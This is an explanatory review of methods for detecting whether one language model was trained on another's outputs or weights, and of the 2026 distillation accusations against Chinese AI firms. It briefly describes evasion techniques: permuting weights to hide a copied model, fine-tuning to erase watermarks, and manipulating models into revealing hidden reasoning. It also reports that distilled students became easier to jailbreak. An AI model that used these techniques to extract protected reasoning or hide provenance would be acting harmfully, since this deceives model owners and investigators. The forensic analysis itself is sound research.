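An investigator can't tell from a ranking of candidates how often a model that wasn't trained on the teacher's outputs would look just as suspicious. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, estimate this by training their own "shadow models" from the same base model on the same questions. Half learn the teacher's reasoning, and the other half learn only reference answers.

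The investigator measures how well each shadow model predicts the teacher's reasoning on question $i$. This gives two bell curves, one for the distilled shadows and one for the independent shadows. The suspect's own value $g_i$ then receives a score, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

$$\lambda_i = \log\frac{p(g_i \mid \text{distilled})}{p(g_i \mid \text{independent})}, \qquad \Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i$$

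In Chen and Du's experiment, a single question barely distinguished distilled models from the others, with an AUC of at most 0.67. Adding the scores over 500 questions separated the two groups completely, because a small average difference grows faster than the noise as questions are added. If distilled models scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on each question, and the questions were independent, the totals would differ by $0.2\sqrt{500}$, or about 4.5 standard deviations.

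The p-value comes from comparing the suspect's total with those of $M$ independent shadows:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{m : \Lambda_m^{\text{ind}} \ge \Lambda_{\text{suspect}}\}}{M+1}$$

With 50 independent shadows, a suspect that scores higher than all of them gets $p = 1/51$, or about 0.02. That is the lowest p-value possible with 50 shadows, and reaching 0.001 would take 999. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B for the suspects, the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one. Suspects trained on paraphrased reasoning scored lower, but the test still flagged them at the 5% level.

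This is a small study, and its conditions favour the investigator. The suspect models went through the same training procedure as the shadow models, on questions the investigator also had. A company could find those questions in its logs if it knew which customer was collecting its answers, but an outsider could not. Shadow models of frontier size would also be very expensive to train.

Chen and Du's choice of innocent models is also a problem. Their independent shadows learned from reference answers, but a real developer who never copied this teacher may well have trained on another model's reasoning. That developer's model could score higher than all 50 independent shadows simply because it writes like a reasoning model. A fairer comparison would include shadows trained on other teachers, especially teachers similar to the accused developer's stated source.

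### Planting traces in the teacher's answers

The owner of a teacher model can watermark its answers to make later training on them detectable. Before each new token, one common kind of watermark uses a secret key and the last few tokens to split the vocabulary randomly into a "green" half and a "red" half. The teacher then picks green tokens slightly more often. A student trained on enough of this text learns the same preference, and only someone with the key can detect it.

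To test a suspect, the owner checks what fraction $g$ of its tokens is green. For a model that never learned from the marked text, the expected fraction is $\gamma$, usually one half. With $n$ tokens in different contexts, a cautious p-value is

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

If 51% of 10,000 tokens are green, $p$ is 0.14, which is weak evidence. The same percentage over 50,000 tokens gives about 0.00005.

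Raising every green token equally wastes much of the effort, because some are absurd in context and a student won't learn to use them. In February 2026, Xu, Robey and colleagues, in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, used a small stand-in for the unknown student to decide which tokens to favour. They change the score of token $t$ in proportion to

$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbf{1}[t \in \text{green}] - L)$$

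where $q_t$ is the stand-in's probability for the token and $L$ is the total probability it gives to green tokens. If $L$ is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets a boost of 0.2, and one with a probability of 0.001 gets 0.0005.

Xu and colleagues tested this on maths problems with a student that differed from the stand-in and whose text was all they could see. At a threshold that produced no false alarms in 100 trials, their method detected 55% of the students, and the ordinary watermark detected 24%. The teacher solved about two thirds of the problems under either method. Stronger marks are easier to detect but reduce the teacher's accuracy more. It solved about 80% of the problems at a lower strength and 52% at a higher one. A company might therefore mark only the answers to customers it suspects of harvesting them, but the trace weakens as the student trains on fewer marked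 answers.

In October 2026, researchers at Meta published a more sensitive test for watermarks in *Watermark Basins*. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) found that training on marked text moves a student's weights in a direction specific to the key, as well as in the direction needed for the task. Their test looks for that direction using only the suspect's text:

1. They feed the suspect's answers to a small, fixed model and compute the gradient, the change in its weights that would make those answers more likely. They do the same for the teacher's answers under the true key and under 999 decoy keys.
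2. They remove the part of every gradient that is common among models with no watermark, since this mostly reflects the task and format.
3. They measure the angle between what is left of the suspect's gradient and each key's gradient, and see where the true key ranks.

If the true key ranks first out of 1,000, the p-value is 0.001. This p-value is valid because the key was chosen at random, as with the marked documents described earlier. Across 1,200 student models with 24 architectures, the test detected 79% at a 0.1% false-alarm rate when the watermark was easiest to detect, while an older test based on counting tokens detected 29%. With the hardest watermark setting, the newer test detected 45% and the older one about 1%.

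The most useful experiment for studying refusals kept the same student models and changed the questions. Developers had trained these students on maths answers from the OpenR1-Math collection. The table shows how many of 100 students the new test detected at a 1% false-alarm rate, with the easiest watermark setting.

| Prompts used in the test | Students detected |
|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math | 100 |
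| MATH | 74 |
| GSM8K | 14 |
| Code | 5 |
| Chat | 1 |

One detection in 100 is no more than chance would produce. A student model can therefore carry an unmistakable trace of its teacher in maths but none that this test can detect in conversation. Stock refusals would be even harder to test, because a watermark depends on having several plausible tokens to choose from, and a model that almost always writes "I'm sorry, but I can't" has few such choices.

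With the hardest watermark setting, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training data was watermarked, but it detected over 90% of student models once the share reached 75%. Reinforcement learning after distillation left the trace detectable, but further fine-tuning on other text could hide almost all of it.

Some commercial models now produce watermarked text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists which of its models do, and says that six of the older ones may not watermark reliably when a user changes the temperature or other sampling settings. A developer who collects answers for training might change those settings anyway. Chang and colleagues tested four watermarking schemes but no Claude model, so their detection rates may not apply to models trained on Claude's outputs.

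### Models that name the wrong maker

Chat models sometimes identify themselves as another company's product, and people often take this as proof that they were trained on that company's outputs. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer at least once. Five named OpenAI, four named Anthropic and four named DeepSeek, with some naming more than one.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to quantify such slips. They asked eight chat models adversarial questions about who made them, where and with whose technology, and used a judge model to count the answers that contradicted the facts. Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-V3 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus gave the most contradictory answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none.

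The same paper gives good reasons to distrust this measure. Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on GPT outputs, so Phi-4 should have been among the models that most often misidentified themselves. But it usually said that Microsoft had made it, alone or with OpenAI, probably because Microsoft had cleaned up the data that dealt with identity. The table gives the share of answers in which a model claimed to be some other known model, and shows how easily these slips disappear in later training.

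| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues interpret the higher rates as more distillation in the base models. They also mention a simpler explanation, that base models are trained on chatbot conversations from the web and haven't been trained to give their own names. Fine-tuning then trains the model to give its own name but doesn't remove what it learned from other models' text. A low rate is therefore weak evidence of independence, and a high rate may only show that the developer was careless about training the model to identify itself.

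For their second measure, a judge rates how similar a model's answers are to GPT-4o's in style, logic and detail, from 1 to 5. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Phi-4 4.05 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74. The range is narrow, and Phi-4, which is known to have been trained on GPT-4o's outputs, scored below Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, whose training is in dispute. The researchers showed that training a Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers raised its score, but they used the same questions for training and testing. The score can rise because of distillation or because two capable models solve a problem in the same sensible way.

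Lee and colleagues observed that Qwen-Max, under pressure, repeatedly said it would not engage in role-play and then introduced itself as Claude. References to Claude made up 32% of its most serious slips, and Claude's own answers were strikingly similar. The researchers conclude that Qwen-Max had absorbed Claude's safety training. A particular refusal combined with a particular name is stronger evidence than either alone, and it suggests that text from Claude reached the model. It can't show whether Alibaba collected that text from Claude or found it in a public dataset of conversations.

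*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), an earlier study of identity confusion, lists two further possibilities. The company may be running the other company's model under its own name, or the claim may be a hallucination. Hallucination is plausible because a model without clear information about its developer will tend to name the most famous candidate. Lee and colleagues saw something similar when they asked about "PersonGPT", a product that doesn't exist, and several models described its developer.

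### Why refusals may not pass from teacher to student

Developers who train on a rival's answers usually want its skill at coding, maths or reasoning. They can get this without sending the rival's model any harmful requests, and then they collect few refusals or none. The new model's refusals will instead reflect its own base model and safety training, so a missing template doesn't rule out training on the rival's answers. If the template is present, the developer may have taken it from ShareGPT or another public dataset without using the rival's model.

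Finding a teacher's refusal template in a model is only weak evidence of distillation, and not finding it is only weak evidence against, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 developers trained models on a certain teacher's answers. Twenty of them also collected conversations and kept the refusals, so their models have the teacher's template. Of the other 80, eight got the template from a public dataset. Another 100 developers never used the teacher, but ten of them got the template from the same dataset. The template therefore appears in 28 models from the first group and 10 from the second. If an investigator started with even odds, finding the template would raise the probability of distillation to 74%, while not finding it would lower the probability only to 44%.

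Experiments on safety after distillation mostly support this argument, though none measured whether a particular sentence passed from teacher to student. *DART* (2026), which trained a model to judge when demographic differences matter, found that the student acquired its teacher's reasoning but not the restraint that kept the teacher's outputs safe. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that had been altered to refuse nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless requests. Its student became safer without refusing harmless requests. The method is designed to produce that outcome, so the result shows that a student can learn from a teacher without copying its refusals, not that students normally do.

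*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained student models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, some a sentence long and others careful and detailed. The students became easier to talk into harmful answers. A student can evidently learn from a teacher's refusals without learning when to refuse, so two models with the same wording may still decline different requests.

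The evidence on the other side comes from models trained on R1's outputs. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied one such model, based on Llama, and found that whether it refused often depended on the opening sentence of its reasoning. The patterns also held in another, based on Qwen. Since Llama and Qwen are unrelated base models, the shared training on R1's outputs is the natural explanation, but DeepSeek made both of the trained models and may have trained them alike in other ways. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that distillation had mixed effects. Distilled models refused more often when asked for private information, but not often enough when asked about events after their training data ended.

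Later training can also remove refusals that a student copied from its teacher. In OpenAI's experiments with rule-based rewards, reinforcement learning for helpfulness alone completely erased a refusal style that fine-tuning had taught. But R1's sentence patterns survived further training in all 12 models that Jang and colleagues examined, presumably because ordinary answers also contain the teacher's grammar, so a student trains on far more examples of it than of refusals.

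Sorting a student model's refusals by subject can help show which of the teacher's outputs it was trained on. A developer who collected the teacher's coding answers would probably have picked up some of its refusals to write malware, but none of its refusals to discuss self-harm. A student that uses the teacher's wording only when refusing coding requests is therefore more likely to have been trained on coding answers than on general conversations. If it uses that wording for every subject, a conversation dataset or a broader collection of outputs is more likely. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction, but it would be easy to train one student on a teacher's coding answers and another on its conversations, then ask both the same harmful questions.

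## Comparing refusal behaviour inside the networks

An investigator with the weights of two models can compare their internal processing before either generates any text. As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's internal state. Harmful prompts tend to produce different states from harmless ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* measured this difference by subtracting the average state on harmless prompts from the average state on harmful ones. The result is called the refusal vector. In February 2026, Xu and Sheng proposed using this vector to identify a model's family in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*.

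### Computing the fingerprint

For each layer $\ell$, Xu and Sheng take the internal state at the last token of every prompt. They average the states over the harmful prompts, $\mu_\ell^{(h)}$, and over the harmless ones, $\mu_\ell^{(s)}$. The layer's refusal vector is the difference, scaled to a length of 1 so that only its direction matters:

$$\mathbf{r}_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell^{(h)} - \mu_\ell^{(s)}}{\lVert \mu_\ell^{(h)} - \mu_\ell^{(s)} \rVert}$$

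They then average these vectors over a set $\mathcal{L}$ containing the middle 90% of layers, and rescale the result:

$$\mathbf{f} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \mathbf{r}_\ell, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{f}} = \frac{\mathbf{f}}{\lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert}$$

In a model with 32 layers, this leaves out only the first and the last. The similarity of models $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between their fingerprints, $\hat{\mathbf{f}}_a \cdot \hat{\mathbf{f}}_b$. To compute it, the investigator multiplies the fingerprints number by number and adds the products. The cosine is 1 if the fingerprints point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

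Suppose a model had two layers and each internal state had only two numbers. In the first layer, the harmful average is (4, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the layer's vector, (0.6, 0.8). In the second layer, averages of (6, 4) and (2, 1) give (0.8, 0.6). The mean of the two vectors is (0.7, 0.7), which rescales to a fingerprint of (0.71, 0.71). A second model with the fingerprint (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.99 to this one. A model at (1, 0) would score 0.71, and one at (0.71, −0.71) would score 0.

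### Results for derived models

In their main test, Xu and Sheng matched all 76 derived models to the correct family out of six. The table shows the similarities from a separate test, in which they compared seven base models with one derivative of each kind.

| Change to the model | Similarity to the parent |
|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.966–0.993 |
| Adapters | 0.795–0.961 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.681–0.934 |
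| Merging | 0.669–0.785 |

Similarities between eight independently trained models ranged from −0.018 to 0.031. Two models that had lost their safety training still scored about 0.5. Both come from Llama 3, but the paper lists only Llama 3.1 as a base, so the version difference may explain part of the drop.

Xu and Sheng write that standard derivatives exceed 0.80, but 10 of the 28 in their table do not, including all seven merges. Even the lowest is far above any unrelated pair, so the mistake does not undermine the matching. But an investigator who used 0.80 as a cut-off could wrongly conclude that a merged model is not a derivative.

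Pruning, which deletes weights that seem to contribute little, reduced similarity far more. A pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored between 0.29 and 0.34 against other Llama derivatives, not against its parent. One of those derivatives is a quantized copy that should be almost identical to the parent, so the pruned model's similarity to the parent is probably also about 0.3.

The main test left out pruned models, distilled models and models without safety training, so its perfect score applies only to the four gentler changes in the table. The test used hashes, short strings of bits that record which side of many random planes a vector lies on. Xu and Sheng suggest treating models with hash scores below 0.2 as unrelated. The pruned model scored 0.08 to 0.16, so this rule would have classed it as unrelated to the model it was made from.

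Results from Chhabra and Khalili (2025) support the figures for quantization. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they found similarities of 0.99 or more after quantizing two Llama chat models, and 0.34 to 0.90 after pruning half the weights. They used the single most effective vector instead of an average over layers. In four of their five pruned models, that vector came from a different layer or token than before, which could lower the similarity by itself. The similarity for the fifth was 0.90. Pruning therefore doesn't always destroy the fingerprint, and averaging over fixed layers may not be the best way to find it.

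Fine-tuned models probably score lower than quantized ones because training moves the vector. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that ordinary instruction tuning made the vector drift in every model tested, most of all early in training and in the layers nearest the output. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* applied three kinds of safety training to the same base models, and each produced a vector that differed from the base model's and from the other two. Training on written-out reasoning produced the most distinctive change. Two models with the same base and a similarity of 0.7 may therefore have had very different safety training.

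Xu and Sheng describe 5,000 harmful prompts from "standard safety benchmarks like AdvBench" and JailbreakBench. AdvBench has 520 prompts and JailbreakBench has 100, so about 4,400 must have come from sources they don't name. They report that 500 prompts give nearly the same vector as the full set, with a similarity above 0.98, and Chhabra and Khalili needed only 128 of each kind. If the unnamed prompts include many near-duplicates, a sample of 500 would closely match the full set for that reason alone, though the results may well hold up with other prompts.

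### Why unrelated models score near zero

Two separately trained networks don't share a coordinate system, which explains the near-zero scores more simply than the idea that every family refuses in its own way. The 17th number in one model's internal state has no connection with the 17th number in another's, because each network started from different random weights. Two models could recognise and refuse harmful requests in exactly the same way and still have perpendicular vectors.

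The size of the scores fits this explanation. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions usual in models of this size. The root-mean-square similarity across Xu and Sheng's 28 unrelated pairs is 0.015. Any other contrast, such as cooking questions against maths questions, should give similarly low scores between unrelated models, and might also stay stable between parent and descendant. Xu and Sheng did not test such a contrast, so their results don't show that refusal makes a better fingerprint than any other subject.

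Some of the comparisons are between vectors of different lengths, for which cosine is undefined. Qwen2.5-7B's internal states have 3,584 numbers and Llama-3.1-8B's have 4,096, yet Xu and Sheng report a cosine of −0.011 between them and don't explain how they got it. Cutting the longer vector or padding the shorter one with zeros would produce a number, but it would be close to zero whatever the models had in common. Hashing doesn't solve the problem, because vectors of different lengths need different random planes.

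This also makes the main test easier than it sounds. Among the seven base models, Gemma 2B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B each have a unique vector length. Llama-3.1-8B shares its length with Mixtral, and Llama-3.1-70B shares its length with Falcon-40B. Quantization, adapters, fine-tuning and merging normally leave the length unchanged, so an investigator could have narrowed each derived model to one or two candidates by reading its configuration file.

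Because the fingerprint depends on coordinates, a developer can easily hide a copied model. The developer can reorder the numbers in every internal state, along with all the weights that use them, without changing the model's answers. In the two-number example, a fingerprint of (1, 0) would become (0, 1), and the copy's similarity to the original would be zero. Xu and Sheng acknowledge that they did not test deliberate attacks.

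### Other fingerprints that use the weights

On 48 of Xu and Sheng's test cases, refusal vectors identified the right family every time, but so did HuRef and REEF, two older methods that also require the weights. Xu and Sheng accept that their method is no more accurate, but argue that it takes less storage and can reveal tampering with safety training.

*REEF* (2024) avoids the coordinate problem. It gives both models the same $m$ prompts and records, for each model, how similar its internal states are for every pair of prompts. It then compares the two patterns:

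$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,X)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Y)}}$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' states, and HSIC measures how closely their patterns of similarity between prompts agree. If both models represent prompts 3 and 7 similarly and prompt 12 differently, the score rises, even if their vectors have different lengths or order their entries differently.

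The weakness is that unrelated models also learn to group prompts in similar ways. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs from seven families, counting a score of at least 0.5 as a match. HuRef has two measures. One compares the weights directly, and the other compares products of weights that stay the same under reordering. The direct measure can't handle one kind of quantized model, so its results cover slightly fewer pairs.

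| Method | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|
| HuRef, direct comparison | 91.7% | 100% |
| HuRef, products of weights | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | 100% | 0% |
| Tang and colleagues' method | 100% | 100% |

Part of REEF's problem is statistical. With 200 prompts and 8,192 numbers per state, Tang and colleagues got a score of 0.976 for two sets of random noise. A corrected formula reduced this to 0.001, but seven unrelated language models still averaged 0.69. Copies of the same models with random weights averaged 0.46, so training seems to make models more alike. Tang and colleagues instead propose measuring how strongly each layer changes the internal state, relative to the state's size. This method did best in a test they designed, and no one else appears to have repeated the result.

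REEF's record is disputed, however. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports REEF scores of only 0.13 to 0.18 between Llama 2 and six unrelated models. Both teams took their prompts from the TruthfulQA test set, so the choice of questions doesn't obviously explain the gap. Investigators using REEF should measure unrelated models in the same setup before interpreting a score.

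The difficulty of a ranking test also depends on the wrong answers it includes. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) tested whether methods could pick a model's direct parent from up to 19 candidates, including the model's siblings and other relatives. REEF ranked the parent first in 15 of 22 cases. Xu and Sheng tested only whether the model's family could be identified, and nobody seems to have tried refusal vectors on the harder task of finding the direct parent.

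Other methods use only the weights and need no prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe each weight matrix by how quickly its largest eigenvalues decrease. These eigenvalues measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs. They matched 98.4% of 128 models to the correct family out of eight. But Llama 1 scored 0.92 against Llama 2, which Meta trained separately, while a merged model scored only 0.80 to 0.87 against the models it was made from. So the method can rank candidates well, but it gives no safe threshold for deciding that two models are related. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) uses similar quantities, taken from products of weight matrices. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it gave the same two Llama models a score of 0.94.

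*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a yes-or-no answer on whether two models are related. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, whose order depends on the random starting weights. The test pairs every unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. The matches are in random order if the models are unrelated, but if one descends from the other, unit 1 tends to match unit 1, unit 2 to match unit 2, and so on. With four units, a perfect match would have a 1 in 24 chance of happening by luck, and with thousands of units it essentially never happens.

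Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same architecture, and it gave very small p-values for all 69 related pairs. It did not wrongly flag two models they had trained on the same data from different random starts, even though the models' behaviour could easily suggest that they were related. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral AI, is related to Llama 2 70B. Reordering the units defeats this test, so Zhu and colleagues built a second one that checks whether two parts of the same layer give the same pairing. The second test withstands reordering, but its p-values lack the first test's mathematical guarantee.

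### What the vector and the wording each measure

The refusal vector comes from the last token of the prompt, before the model has chosen any words for its answer. It captures how the network separates two sets of prompts. Base models already show this separation, so it partly predates safety training. The wording of a refusal depends on the examples and rewards the developer used later, so the vector and the wording can each change without the other.

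In LLMmap's tests, UltraMedical refused in a very different style from its parent, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Xu and Sheng's derivatives appear to include the same model, and its similarity of 0.73 to a quantized copy of the parent clearly shows a connection that is not apparent from its refusals.

If a developer instead trains an unrelated network on another model's refusals, the student can learn to write "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" word for word. But this training doesn't favour the teacher's internal coordinates, so the student's refusal vector should be unrelated to the teacher's, even if it refuses exactly the same requests.

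Xu and Sheng label one model they tested as distilled, but its scores don't contradict this. DeepSeek made that model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on R1's answers, so its scores of 0.53 to 0.63 against four other Llama derivatives reflect the Llama weights it started from. A test for copied outputs would have to compare it with R1, which this method can't do because R1's internal states have 7,168 numbers and Llama's have 4,096. REEF could make the comparison, but unrelated models may already score so high on it that any effect of the copying would be hard to see. Zhu and colleagues avoid confusing copied outputs with inherited weights by counting a student trained only on another model's outputs as independent.

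The table gives the most likely explanations when an investigator has both kinds of evidence.

| Refusal vector | Refusal wording | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | One model descends from the other, or both come from the same chat model |
| Similar | Different | Shared weights, with new refusals added later |
| Unrelated | Similar | Shared data, training on outputs, web text or coincidence |
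| Unrelated | Different | No sign of a connection, though pruning or reordering could hide shared weights |

The first row has another possible explanation. Two companies could start from the same base model and train it on the same public refusals, without either using the other's chat model. The shared base would make the vectors similar, and the shared dataset would make the wording similar. To tell whether one company instead built on the other's chat model, an investigator would need to compare the weights of both chat models with those of the base. If one did, the two chat models should share changes from the base.

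## Judging accusations of copying between companies

When one company accuses another of copying its model, it can use account records to show who collected the model's answers. It is harder to show that the accused company then trained a product on those answers, because the accuser can't see a rival's training run and has to infer what happened from the finished model. In the disputes of 2026, American companies published a lot about accounts and traffic but almost nothing about the style of the text that the accused companies' models produce.

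### Anthropic's February account

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers to improve their own models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. By its count, MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 150,000, or 1% of the total.

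Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same users. It used the metadata to trace accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to match others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fit the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

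Anthropic also looked at the wording of the requests, which included thousands of variations on one prompt aimed at the same skill. It did not compare any Chinese model's answers with Claude's.

If the records are as Anthropic describes them, they are far better evidence of collection than a shared refusal could be, because unrelated customers rarely send synchronised requests from accounts that share payment methods, while unrelated companies can easily write the same apology. Anthropic did not publish the logs, so outsiders cannot check its description. The evidence that the companies trained on the answers is weaker. It is strongest for MiniMax, because Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

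OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek 11 days earlier in a memo to US lawmakers. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and pointed to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees.

### The September threat report

By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies. The table combines Anthropic's February figures with those in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

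| Company | February account | September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
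| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | |
| SenseTime | not accused | no figure | |

The totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, DeepSeek 860,000 and Moonshot 250,000. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to two senators. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* lists the letter's figures as 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. This period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two counts can't be added.

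An exchange is also not the same as a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up answers it had already harvested, and Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of some answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an analysis by a researcher who helped build Olmo, describes most distillation as fairly benign work of this kind, in which developers spend many tokens refining data they already have. It adds that distillation helps most with skills for which a developer has no training pipeline of its own.

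The September report makes a more direct claim about training than the February account did. Anthropic states that Alibaba converted Claude's written-out reasoning into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it knows. The companies may have revealed their training methods in their requests to Claude. Alibaba used Claude to help build its model-development infrastructure, and SenseTime used it to write a distillation pipeline and monitor training runs, so those requests may have contained code and plans. Such material would be much stronger evidence than a resemblance between models, but Anthropic has not made any public.

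Two of the cases also limit what an outsider can learn from a chatbot's answers. Anthropic reports that Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and displayed the replies as Kimi's. DeepSeek did the same to selected users of third-party coding tools. An investigator who compared Kimi's answers with Claude's during that time could have been comparing two sets of answers from Claude.

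### The government advisory

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

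For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the models each company supposedly used as teachers and the skills it wanted. They don't say how they know this or compare any outputs.

Some of the agencies' dates can't be right. They say DeepSeek collected data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, and released R1 in early 2025. But their list of teacher models includes Claude 3.7, which came out after R1, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, which could explain Claude 3.7 but not GPT-5, unless the stated collection period is also wrong.

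The claims about Moonshot are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report from the same month. The agencies state that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Anthropic wrote that only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is one that Zhipu abandoned. The requests Moonshot forwarded went mostly to Opus, an older line of Claude models. The agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic lacked or left out. Still, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, only about five weeks before Moonshot released K3 in mid-July. That is enough time to fine-tune a model on Fable's answers, but too little for Fable to have shaped most of K3's training.

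The agencies' list of Moonshot's teachers also includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI lets anyone download that model, so Moonshot could have trained on its answers without opening an account. All this is a reason not to rely on the advisory to identify which teacher shaped which model, though it doesn't show that the central accusation is false.

Later events may help test the claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. In October, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90% to 99% (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). If the agencies are right and other American companies close the same gaps, Chinese models should start to fall further behind. This could take a while, because the Chinese companies can keep using the answers they have already saved.

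### OpenAI's report on Moonshot

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning that its models produce before they answer. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning as visible text. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or access stored conversations.

OpenAI identified the campaign from a pattern in the requests. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), low-level activity began on 1 July, and OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down.

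That peak works out at only four prompts per user, compared with nearly 700 exchanges per account in Anthropic's February figures. A company that looked only for unusually busy accounts would probably have missed it.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for this. OpenAI told the outlet it was withholding further details for security reasons. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply.

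Kimi K3 was already public when the campaign's traffic peaked, so only the low-level activity of early July could have contributed to the original release. Later Kimi models could have used anything collected after that, but OpenAI's figures cover attempts to collect reasoning and don't show that anyone trained on it.

### Replies from China and from independent researchers

The accused companies have said very little, and most replies have come from the Chinese government. The Ukrainian news article *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026) reported on 20 July that the Chinese firms had not responded to the accusations. At a conference in Shanghai that month, assistant foreign minister Liu Bin called the fuss over distillation mistaken and counterproductive.

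A few days later, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. China rejected the claim and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers outside the government also objected, citing a lack of evidence for distillation, and that some credited K3's own technical innovations. By the end of July, Beijing had made a similar accusation against US companies, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

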